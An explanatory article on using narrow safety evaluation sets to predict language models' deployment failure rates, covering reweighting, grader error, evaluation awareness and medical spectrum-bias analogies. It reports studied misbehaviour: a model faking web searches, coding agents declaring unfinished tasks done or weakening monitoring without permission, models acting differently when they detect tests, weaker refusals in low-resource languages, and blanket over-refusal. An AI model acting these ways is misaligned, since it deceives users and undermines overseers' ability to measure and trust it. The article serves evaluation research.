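# Broadening narrow safety evaluation sets to predict how a model behaves in deployment

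## Evaluation sets, deployment and the gap between them

Before releasing a large language model, developers test it for unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make a poison or telling a user that it has checked a fact when it has not. In most of these tests, someone collects a few hundred or a few thousand cases, runs the model on them and counts the failures. After release, the model answers millions or billions of requests, most of them quite unlike the test cases. Medical researchers face a similar problem, since a diagnostic method that did well on several hundred hospital patients may do worse, or just differently, on everyone else. To predict results for the wider group from the narrow one, researchers need to decide clearly what they want to predict and then do a little arithmetic.

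An *evaluation set* is a fixed collection of test cases used to grade a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how these sets usually originate. The company finds a way a model fails, builds a set of tasks around that failure with defined criteria, and reruns the set on later models to see whether the failure has come back. A case may be a single question, or a small staged workplace with files, software tools and an obstacle, where the model has to work as an *agent*, taking many steps on its own.

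The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. People can grade a few hundred responses, but developers use models to grade larger sets. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, to label the responses in a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They caution that their rates come from this procedure, which may be imperfect. When failures are rare, small grading errors can greatly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 3 responses in 1,000 are real failures, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 1 in 100 of the harmless ones. It will report about 13 failures per 1,000 responses, more than four times the true number.

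The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs and situations a model encounters in real use, including how often each occurs. Frequency matters because an evaluation set could contain every kind of request users make and still misrepresent deployment by having them in the wrong proportions.

A *failure rate* is the share of cases in a stated population on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The rate means little without the population, which people often leave out. Williams and colleagues, for instance, measured rates in ChatGPT traffic from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, excluding business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so their rates describe only that traffic. The unit also matters, because one failure in 10,000 messages is about one a year for someone who sends thirty messages a day.

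### Four things one might want to predict

Predicting how often a failure will occur after release is the most demanding use of an evaluation set. Developers need this rate to judge how much harm to expect or how many incidents their staff will have to review. The number of failures in the set is not enough to estimate it, because developers also need to know how the test cases relate to real traffic.

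Often a developer would be satisfied to know only whether a failure will become more or less common than it was with the last model. Some errors cancel in this comparison. If the test cases are ten times as provocative as real requests, and this inflates both models' scores by the same factor, the comparison is still valid.

An evaluation set can rank models by safety tolerably well even if it is useless for predicting how often each one will fail in deployment. Ranking compares models on the same requests, but when one model replaces another, the users and their requests change as well. A failure can therefore become more common even though the new model handles every kind of request better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour on a safety evaluation for agents with their behaviour at comparable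 points in real use. All six did worse in the test, so the test scores would have been wrong as forecasts for every model. OpenAI nevertheless reports that the models with better test scores tended to do better in real use.

Last, a developer may need to know whether a failure will occur *even once*, for example when a model could give instructions that help someone kill many people. This depends on both the failure rate and the volume of use. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N requests is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, a million requests give a 63% chance of a failure, and five million give more than 99%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares the hundreds to thousands of queries in a typical evaluation set with the billions that deployed models process each day. Because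 of this gap, a failure can be absent from every test case and still be close to certain in deployment. The paper tries to forecast such rare failures from how close the test queries come to producing one.

A published score of 2% might be good evidence for ranking two models, but anyone who treats it as a model's failure rate in deployment will be wrong by a factor that can't be determined from the score.

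### Why the score and the rate differ

A model's score on an evaluation set can differ from the rate of the same behavior in deployment for four reasons: someone chose the cases for a purpose, there are few of them, real use has changed since the set was built, and the model can detect that it is being tested.

Developers usually choose evaluation prompts deliberately. OpenAI's system cards, which report a new model's risks, include results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had already led a model to misbehave. Such a set is useful because a random thousand requests would consist mostly of recipes, emails and homework, and a developer would learn very little from them about dangerous requests. But because the prompts are selected this way, the percentage of failures on the set can't be read directly as a failure rate in deployment. More surprisingly, the set was also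 poor at predicting whether failures would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Deployment simulation, in which they regenerated the next reply in a representative sample of past conversations, did so 92% of the time.

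Choosing prompts because a model failed on them also makes later models look more improved than they are. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that produced a failure once might do so only one time in five. If a tester records the old model's failures and then runs a new model on the same prompts, the new one will look much better even if it is just as likely to fail. Testers can avoid this by rerunning the old model on those prompts and comparing the new model's results with the rerun.

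Even an evaluation set drawn at random from deployment traffic can miss a rare failure if the set is small. One failure that Williams and colleagues tracked is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web-browsing tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. In the deployment of GPT-5.4, their grader found it about 35 times per 100,000 responses. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain 0.35 cases on average and have about a 70% chance of containing none.

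The way people use a model also changes over time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work to a model. They estimated how long each requested task would take an experienced person, and found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. An evaluation set of short coding requests from January would cover little of this longer work. Rates of misbehaviour can also change substantially while a single model is deployed. For the median kind of misbehaviour in the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and its successor. However, OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those months, which makes the comparison less clear.

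*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort tests from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation set as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

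Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, and researchers disagree about the direction when it does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 models with public weights could tell tests from real use better than chance, and that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points under a hypothetical framing. They treat good behaviour in a test as an optimistic upper bound on good behaviour outside it. Hsu and Arnesen found the reverse, with success rates between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in their test than in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their follow-up experiment suggests how both results could be right. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but describing what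 the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The study covered only six models and paired test cases with real ones only approximately. If the finding holds, evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard allowance to the score, because the size and even the sign of the correction would depend on what a given model takes a given test to be about.

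The problem is probably growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

### From a raw score to a deployment rate

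Of these problems, selection is the one that arithmetic can partly undo. Divide deployment into *strata*, groups of similar cases whose share of real traffic someone can estimate. Every request belongs to exactly one stratum, so the overall rate is an average of the rates in the strata, weighted by how much traffic each receives:

deployment failure rate = sum over all strata of (share of traffic × failure rate in the stratum)

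or, in symbols, R = Σ wₕrₕ, where wₕ is the share of traffic in stratum h and rₕ the failure rate there. The formula corrects the proportions *between* strata. It does nothing about selection *within* one. If the tester filled the stratum of hostile prompts with the nastiest hostile prompts on record, its measured rate will be too high for ordinary hostile traffic, and no choice of weights will repair that.

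Take an invented set of 400 cases that tests whether an assistant gives harmful advice. It has four strata of 100 cases each.

| Stratum | Failures in 100 cases | Share of traffic | Contribution to the deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break the safeguards | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 points |
| Plain requests for prohibited material | 8 | 0.9% | 0.072 points |
| Sensitive but legitimate topics | 2 | 9% | 0.180 points |
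| Ordinary requests | 0 | 90% | 0 points |

The model failed 30 of 400 cases, a raw rate of 7.5%. Reweighting lowers the rate to about 0.27%. The two failures on sensitive topics account for two-thirds of that estimate. If the tester had by chance seen four failures on those topics, the estimate would have been 0.45%.

The larger weakness is the zero in the bottom row. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(r(1 − r)/n), gives zero when r is zero, but a hundred cases without a failure don't prove that ordinary requests never fail. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is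 close to 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if there are no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For the hundred ordinary requests, the bound is 3%. Since ordinary requests make up 90% of traffic, they could still add as much as about 2.7 percentage points to the deployment rate, ten times the whole estimate of 0.27%. The 3% bound also assumes that the hundred cases are independent. If the tester had written ten questions and reworded each ten times, they might provide little more information than ten cases, and the bound would rise to about 25%.

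The uncertainty lies in the ordinary cases, which the set has too few of, so adding more hostile cases would hardly reduce it. Even if every attempt to break the safeguards succeeded, those attempts could contribute no more than 0.1 points. Testing 1,000 ordinary cases instead of 100, and still finding no failures, would cut their possible contribution from 2.7 points to 0.27.

The same arithmetic shows how large the errors that reweighting doesn't correct can be. If one percentage point of traffic moves from ordinary requests to attempts to break the safeguards, the estimate rises from 0.27% to 0.47%, even though the model hasn't changed. The model might also recognise the ordinary cases as a test and behave slightly better on them than in real use. If the rate for ordinary requests were one percentage point higher in real use than in the test, the true overall rate would be 0.9 points above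 the estimate. That gap is more than three times the estimate itself, and the evaluation set would not reveal it.

The hostile cases are still useful, because the deployment rate counts every failure equally, whether the model has suggested an unwise diet or explained how to make a nerve agent. At a million requests a day, a thousand would be attempts to break the safeguards and, at the measured rate, about 200 of those would succeed. The first hundred cases are enough to show a developer that such attempts sometimes succeed.

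## Checking whether an existing set predicts deployment

Reweighting gives a developer an estimate of the deployment rate, but the developer can't check whether the estimate is right until the model has been used. For models already in use, the developer can check how well the test scores would have predicted the records of what the models did. If a set would have given poor predictions for the last five models, the developer has little reason to trust it for the next one.

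Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on evaluations someone built. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says it is hard to make sure that such results mean much outside the test settings.

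### Comparing test scores with real records

The check needs several models that people have used for long enough to leave records. A set with no predictive value has an even chance of ranking two models correctly, but only a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five correctly. If each new model is better than the last at everything, though, even a spelling test would rank them correctly by safety. The most informative releases are therefore those after which some failure became more common, because a set that only tracks general progress would wrongly predict an improvement.

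The check should leave out any model whose failures supplied the test cases, because it will look worse than it is. It should also leave out models that saw the questions in training, since they may look too good. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason.

The developer next needs to find the real situations that the test cases imitate. Suppose a test measures whether a coding agent obeys a notice telling it not to edit a file. Most coding sessions contain no such notice, so the developer should compare the test only with sessions in which an agent came across one, starting from the moment it did. The developer should match these sessions to test cases on whatever is likely to affect behaviour, such as how explicit the notice is, how much work it blocks and whether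 the user has asked for something that conflicts with it. The matches should be settled before the developer looks at what the agent did, because afterwards it will be tempting to discard the pairs that disagree. The developer should also count the real cases that match no test case. If 40% of real notices resemble nothing in the test, even perfect agreement on the other 60% supports a forecast only for that 60%.

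The model's set-up also has to match deployment. Ryan notes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that some evaluations switch off the standard safeguards to measure the model's baseline behaviour. That is a sensible way to study the model, but the score will probably be worse than anything users see, because they use the model with its safeguards on.

Developers can draw the real cases from their own traffic, as OpenAI points out. Other researchers depend on users who share their sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from in-house coding agents. Severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission occurred in 1.9%. Someone with a test for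 overselling could compare its score with that 1.8%, as long as the test used the same models and counted failures per session. The sample would have to be large, because with 1,000 sessions the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a true rate of 1.8% could easily come out as 1.2% or 2.4%.

A model's failure rate can be much higher when counted per conversation than per reply. According to Business Standard, Anthropic fails a model on a simulated conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation with ten replies has a 9.6% chance of failing. A developer who compared that with a per-reply rate from deployment would see an almost tenfold gap even if the model behaved the same way in both settings.

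The same grader, with the same instructions, should grade both sides without knowing which side a transcript came from. Even then, it may make different errors on each. If *p* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 2% in both the test and real use, and the grader catches 90% of failures in both. It flags 1% of harmless responses in the test but 3% in real use, where transcripts are longer and messier. It will report 2.8% for the test and 4.7% for real use. To remove this false gap, people need to grade a sample from each side by hand, estimate *s* and *f* separately for each, and solve the equation for *p*:

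p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

This worry is realistic when the grader is a language model. According to Business Standard, Anthropic cautions in its post that model graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses or prefer models from the same company. A grader may also pass a dangerous answer because it comes with a warning.

With both sides graded, the developer can make the comparisons. Take four invented models, released one after another.

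| Model | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in real use | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 1.2% | 20 |
| B | 15% | 0.5% | 30 |
| C | 10% | 0.4% | 25 |
| D | 6% | 0.15% | 40 |

The set ranks all four models correctly and gets the direction of change right at each release, but its scores can't be used as deployment failure rates without adjustment. Model D failed 6% of the cases in the set but only 0.15% in deployment (3 of 2,000).

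The past errors suggest a correction. For the first four models, the test rate was 20 to 40 times the real rate, so if a fifth model fails 5% of the test, its real rate might be between 0.125% and 0.25%. That is a much better forecast than 5%, but four models are too few to trust the range. If the developer had used only the first three models to forecast model D's rate before release, the forecast would have been 0.2% to 0.3%, but the real rate was 0.15%. Leaving out each model in turn like this shows how far off the correction tends to be on a model that wasn't used to set it.

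Real sets can also fail the easier comparisons. For example, Williams and colleagues found that Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change poorly.

### Why a set can rank well and still misstate the rate

A test can rank models correctly even if it distorts their failure rates, as long as it distorts them all in the same way and preserves their order. Suppose t = g(d), where *d* is a model's failure rate in real use, *t* is its failure rate in the test, and *g* is the same increasing function for every model. Then the model with the higher real rate also has the higher test rate, whether *g* multiplies the rate by 30, adds ten points or does something more complicated. The test rates equal the real rates only if *g* leaves every rate unchanged, which is almost never true for a set of deliberately difficult cases.

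A test can rank models wrongly when the distortion differs between them. Hsu and Arnesen found a gap between test and real use that was 27 percentage points wider for one model than for another. If those two models had behaved equally well in real use, the test would still have ranked one far below the other. OpenAI nevertheless found that better test scores tended to go with better real behaviour. Either the models differed enough in real use to outweigh the uneven gaps, or the gaps happened to follow the same order.

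A set can also be biased against the model its makers used to build it. Anthropic warns of this in scenarios that came from a search for striking failures. The searchers kept adjusting the scenarios while testing them on particular models, so another model's lower failure rate may only mean that they hadn't found the version that makes it fail. A ranking of models is more trustworthy if the makers developed the cases on models outside the comparison, or spent equal effort on each model in it.

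Some sets have become so easy that they can't rank models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex System Card*, the company introduced a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, partly because its standard evaluations were close to saturated, meaning that models passed nearly every case. On the harder set, three models scored between 0.666 and 0.958 out of a possible 1. The oldest model, o3, scored lowest in nine of the eleven categories. GPT-5-Codex did better than GPT-5 Thinking in seven categories and worse in four, and OpenAI attributed GPT-5-Codex's slightly lower scores to noise. The harder set could therefore separate the old model from the two newer ones, but it couldn't reliably rank those two.

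Testers can reduce this noise by giving every model the same prompts and analysing the results in pairs. Suppose model A fails 40 of 400 prompts and model B fails 32, a difference of two percentage points. If they had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points, as large as the difference itself. But if they answered the same prompts and both failed on 24 of them, those 24 say nothing about which model is safer. Only the 16 prompts that A alone failed and the 8 that B alone failed matter. With *b* and *c* for those two numbers and *n* for the number of prompts, the standard error is:

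√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 1.2 points. The difference is still less than twice its standard error, so the tester would need more prompts before calling B safer.

### A test of whether agents respect warnings

Hsu and Arnesen made this kind of comparison on working agents in a study published on 3 November 2026. According to Infobae, they used a safety evaluation called Respecting Warnings and took similar real situations from anonymised Codex records. The evaluation's scores were too pessimistic. Such scores usually do less damage than overly optimistic ones, but a developer could still spend months correcting a fault that users seldom encounter.

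In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model. They wrongly did the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. These figures leave out cases where a model thought it was being tested but didn't mention it.

If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, it will also do so in real use that it mistakes for a test. These false alarms make the gap between test and real records understate the effect of that belief. Such mistakes are common. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers an earlier experiment by Needham and colleagues, in which models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use, and all of them guessed "test" too often.

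The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting *prompt injection*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will follow them. An agent that suspects this has a good reason to disregard a warning it finds in a file, which would be correct in a prompt injection test but is a failure in this one.

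Wrong guesses probably explain only part of the gap. The success rate over all test cases was 46.1%, and it would have been about 15 points higher if every run had gone as well as those with the correct guess. That increase is larger than the smallest gap between test and real use but less than half of the largest. The calculation is rough because it compares an average over all six models with the gaps for individual models.

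It also assumes that the guesses caused the behaviour. Some warnings may have been clearer than others, which made it easier both to guess the purpose of the test and to do the right thing. Anthropic's recommendations distinguish observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which change something and measure the effect. Sorting runs by what the model guessed is observational, whereas Hsu and Arnesen's follow-up experiment was causal because they chose what to tell the agent about the objective. The experiment supports the view that the model's idea of the objective affects what it does, but it doesn't show how much of the original gap came from wrong guesses.

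Because the matching was only approximate, another possible explanation for the gap is that the test was harder. People who write test cases tend to make the warning conflict with the task, whereas a warning in ordinary work may be easy to obey without getting in the way. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by rebuilding real situations as test cases and seeing how much of the gap remained. Kumari reports that Anthropic already does something similar, basing some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts and giving them realistic infrastructure.

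Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can group its runs by the objective it inferred and report a success rate for each group. If the rates differ as much as 61.3% and 22.8%, the overall score depends heavily on how often the model infers the right objective. That frequency could change with the next model, even if that model is just as likely to heed warnings. OpenAI expects such changes. According to Infobae, the company believes each generation is better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look deliberate, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

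### Changing the interface, the language or the framing

Most people outside the developers have no deployment records to compare with, but they can change one condition of the test, keep the rest the same, and see whether the score changes. If translating the questions changes the score a lot, the score is unlikely to predict behavior in deployment, where users vary the language and much else. A stable score is weaker evidence that the set does predict deployment, since real use may differ in ways nobody has tested.

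The interface is an obvious condition to vary. Anthropic's criteria for a good evaluation include external validity, meaning that the method of access and the environment should match the risk the evaluator is making claims about. In a chat window, one typed message may contain an entire harmful request. When an agent works through a graphical interface, looking at screens and clicking buttons, the only sign of a harmful purpose may be the contents of a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore assesses safety in agentic work as well as testing the model's safeguards. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several agents together, adds sources of variation to the result.

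An evaluator with scores only from text should treat the graphical interface as an untested stratum. If it carries 5% of traffic, it could add between zero and five percentage points to the failure rate in deployment. If a hundred independent test cases there produced no failures, the rule of three would lower that upper bound to 0.15 points, with 95% confidence. A small test of the graphical interface is therefore worth more than another thousand text questions.

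Language can make a large difference too. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages and on English requests with the same intent. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. In one Igala case, it explained how to prepare sedative and possibly lethal substances because the request presented them as folklore.

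The sizes of these drops are unreliable. The English requests were blunt, such as how to kill someone without getting caught, while those in other languages were presented as part of a story or as cultural research. Faruna found that this framing also made the model more compliant in English, and argues that language had the larger effect, but gives no separate refusal rate for English requests framed this way. The grading program looked for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. With 14 requests per language, a single response changes the rate by seven percentage points. Five refusals out of 14, the nearest count to Igala's 35%, are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 65%.

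Readers are also better off ignoring the paper's summary measure and looking at the refusal rates. Faruna defines *refusal centroid drift* as the share of English refusals that a language loses, or 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in that language and R_EN is the rate in English. For Igala, this is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper instead reports 0.55, the difference between the two rates.

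The direction of the result is easier to believe because it agrees with earlier work. Faruna cites research by Yong and colleagues in which GPT-4 and other models complied with harmful requests much more often when the requests were translated into languages with little training data. A language with 0.5% of traffic can change the overall failure rate by at most half a percentage point, but the failure rate in that language is the one that matters for people who speak only that language. A forecast for all users should therefore include separate rates for the languages they use.

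It is also possible to keep the request the same and change only the context around it. Nayan and colleagues call the resulting difference the *safety validity gap*. If *S* is some measure of safety, such as the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and c₁ and c₂ are two contexts for the same request, then:

safety validity gap = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

In one test, 35 models received 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public evaluation set. With the original wording, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Adding a statement that the situation was real reduced compliance to 12.2%, and adding a statement that a grader would assess the response reduced it to 13.2%. Both statements made the models more cautious, and their average effects differed by only one percentage point.

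The effects on some individual models were much larger than these averages. Under these framings, compliance fell by as much as 44.3 points for one model, while a hypothetical framing raised it by 30.1 points for another, Qwen2-7B. The average difference on 120 harmless control prompts was only 0.14 points, so the testing software did not cause these effects.

The number of differences detected between framings depended on the grader. Only 1 of 140 comparisons showed a significant difference when a program graded the responses by looking for keywords, but 21 did when a language model graded them. An evaluator who relied on keywords would have concluded that framing hardly matters.

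A large safety validity gap is a good reason to distrust a score. A small gap is weaker evidence that the score can be trusted, because a prompt that claims to be real is still part of a test, and real users seldom open by saying their situation is real. The gap is also an absolute value, so a gap of ten points could mean that the test overstates or understates the model's safety. Forecasters need the signed differences, which Nayan and colleagues also report.

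### Question format and refusal rates

According to Ryan, Anthropic warns in a post that safety results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the answer options are arranged. In deployment, users rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from. A multiple-choice test about deceiving a customer measures whether the model can pick out the honest answer, not whether it would write an honest message when the truth will lose the sale. Similarly, asking a model to describe what it would do as an agent doesn't test what it does when acting as one. To check whether format affects the results, a tester can shuffle the options, ask the same questions in open-ended form and compare the scores. If the models rank differently, the ranking depends partly on the format.

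Models can also recognise a test by its format. Several models that Nayan and colleagues studied seemed able to tell tests from real use, but were mostly reacting to exam-style layout. The researchers then varied format and purpose independently, so that some prompts from ordinary use looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's score for distinguishing tests from real use fell from 0.676 to 0.508, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For a model like this, rewriting the questions in an everyday style might remove most of its ability to recognise the test.

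Many safety sets count refusals, which are easy to grade but a poor measure of safe behaviour. Anthropic says that a safety evaluation should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Some relevant requests are innocent, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could hurt someone. A model that refused every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. According to Ryan, Anthropic also argues that a flat refusal is rarely the right response in biology or cybersecurity. The model should help with legitimate work and withhold the operational details that would enable harm. Drawing that line takes subject knowledge, so Anthropic recommends that specialists in the field and in measurement work on the evaluation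 together.

A refusal score can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose there are 1,000 real requests on sensitive subjects, of which 10 are harmful. One model refuses all 1,000. Another refuses 9 of the 10 harmful requests and, by mistake, 20 of the 990 harmless ones. On a test of only harmful requests, the first model scores 100% and the second 90%. In real use, the first handles 990 requests badly and the second 21. Which model is safer depends on how bad the one harmful answer is, but the refusal score omits the wrongly refused harmless requests that it has to be weighed against. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

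Counting refusals can mislead even when every request is the same. Nayan and colleagues tested a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 2,587 pairs of prompts. Under a hypothetical framing, its outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but its compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Nearly all the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, which made up more than 70% of responses under both framings. Whether the hypothetical framing made the model less safe depends on what those answers contained, which a refusal count doesn't measure.

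## What medicine learned from testing on selected patients

Medical researchers have worked with selected cases for much longer than AI developers have, and they have measured how far the selection distorts their results. Researchers usually try a new blood test for a cancer first on patients known to have it and on healthy volunteers. This is a sensible first step because it is quick and cheap, and a test that can't tell those two groups apart is useless. But doctors will use the test on people whose diagnosis they don't yet know. Many of those with the cancer will be at an early stage, when there is less for the test to detect, and those without it have often come to the clinic because something else is wrong. The course notes in UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explain that researchers who recruit the ill and the healthy separately tend to end up with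 people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies as having it. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. In the earlier equation for correcting a grader's errors, *s* was the grader's sensitivity and *f* was 1 minus its specificity. A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely she is to be ill. That is the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are right. It also depends on the *prevalence*, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

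positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

### Why accuracy falls in the clinic

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, measured in a study where half the people were ill. The table shows how it would perform on 10,000 people in the study and in two versions of an ordinary clinic.

| | Study, half ill | Clinic, 1% ill, same accuracy | Clinic, 1% ill, harder patients |
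|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90%, 95% | 90%, 95% | 70%, 85% |
| Ill people with a positive result | 4,500 | 90 | 70 |
| Other people with a positive result | 250 | 495 | 1,485 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 15% | 4.5% |

The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in the first two columns. In the second, however, people without the disease outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more false positives than true positives. In the third column, milder cases reduce the sensitivity to 70%, and conditions that resemble the disease reduce the specificity to 85%. Doctors would then see about 21 false positives for each true positive.

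A researcher who knows the prevalence in the clinic can calculate the first fall in advance by putting 1% into the formula. This is the same reweighting as before, with the ill and the well as the two strata. It can't account for the second fall, because the people inside each stratum have changed. A researcher who only reweighted would tell doctors that 15% of positive results were right, more than three times the true share. An AI developer who checks a grader only on blatant failures and plainly harmless replies has the same problem.

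The second fall comes from *spectrum bias*, the error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when the study's patients differ from those doctors will use the test on. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of ill and well people can make a test look better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that had raised hopes of a blood test for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors were enthusiastic about both and then disappointed, which Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better studies might have prevented. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted had earlier held that sensitivity and specificity depended on the disease and not on the population, which would mean that reweighting was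 always enough.

They didn't use the term "spectrum bias" themselves, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) point out in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Some researchers prefer "spectrum effect" because a figure from a narrow group is correct for that group. A failure rate on hostile prompts could likewise be called correct for those prompts.

Usher-Smith and colleagues write that when a test moves from a high-risk population to a low-risk one, its sensitivity typically falls and its specificity rises. The invented test instead lost specificity because its first controls were healthy volunteers, who are even less likely to get a false positive than ordinary patients without the disease.

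*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case of the more typical pattern. Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds the patient records of many hospitals, offers a score for identifying patients near the end of life. Among people with metastatic cancer, of whom 23% died within the period studied, a cut-off of 45 gave a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70%. Among people aged 65 or over, of whom 2.7% died, the same cut-off gave a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98%. Reweighting the cancer figures only for the lower death rate would have predicted a positive predictive value of about 5.5% in the older population. The actual value was 22%, so the prediction was wrong by a factor of four, this time because it was too pessimistic.

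### How much the choice of patients matters

To compare studies of many different tests, researchers need a single measure of accuracy. They often use the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds of one among everyone else:

diagnostic odds ratio = sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

For the invented test, the diagnostic odds ratio is 9 × 19, or 171, in the study and about 13 in the clinic with harder patients. The *relative* diagnostic odds ratio compares studies of the same test. It is the ratio found in studies with a given design flaw, divided by the ratio in studies without it. A value above 1 means the flaw makes the test look better.

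*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. The diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of a test's accuracy, was 2.2 times as high in studies that confirmed positive and negative results by different methods as in studies that used the same method for both. It was 1.3 times as high when the person making the final diagnosis knew the new test's result. Lijmer and colleagues concluded that studies were particularly prone to overestimating accuracy when their patients were unrepresentative or when they used different methods to confirm the diagnosis.

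In 2006 other researchers repeated the analysis on 487 further studies, only one of which had no design flaw. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a relative ratio of 4.9, the largest they found. But only five studies used that design, and the 95% confidence interval was 0.6 to 37, so the true average effect could be very large or absent. In those five studies, which covered two tests, the design greatly inflated the accuracy of a laboratory test for bacterial infection but had much less effect on that of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

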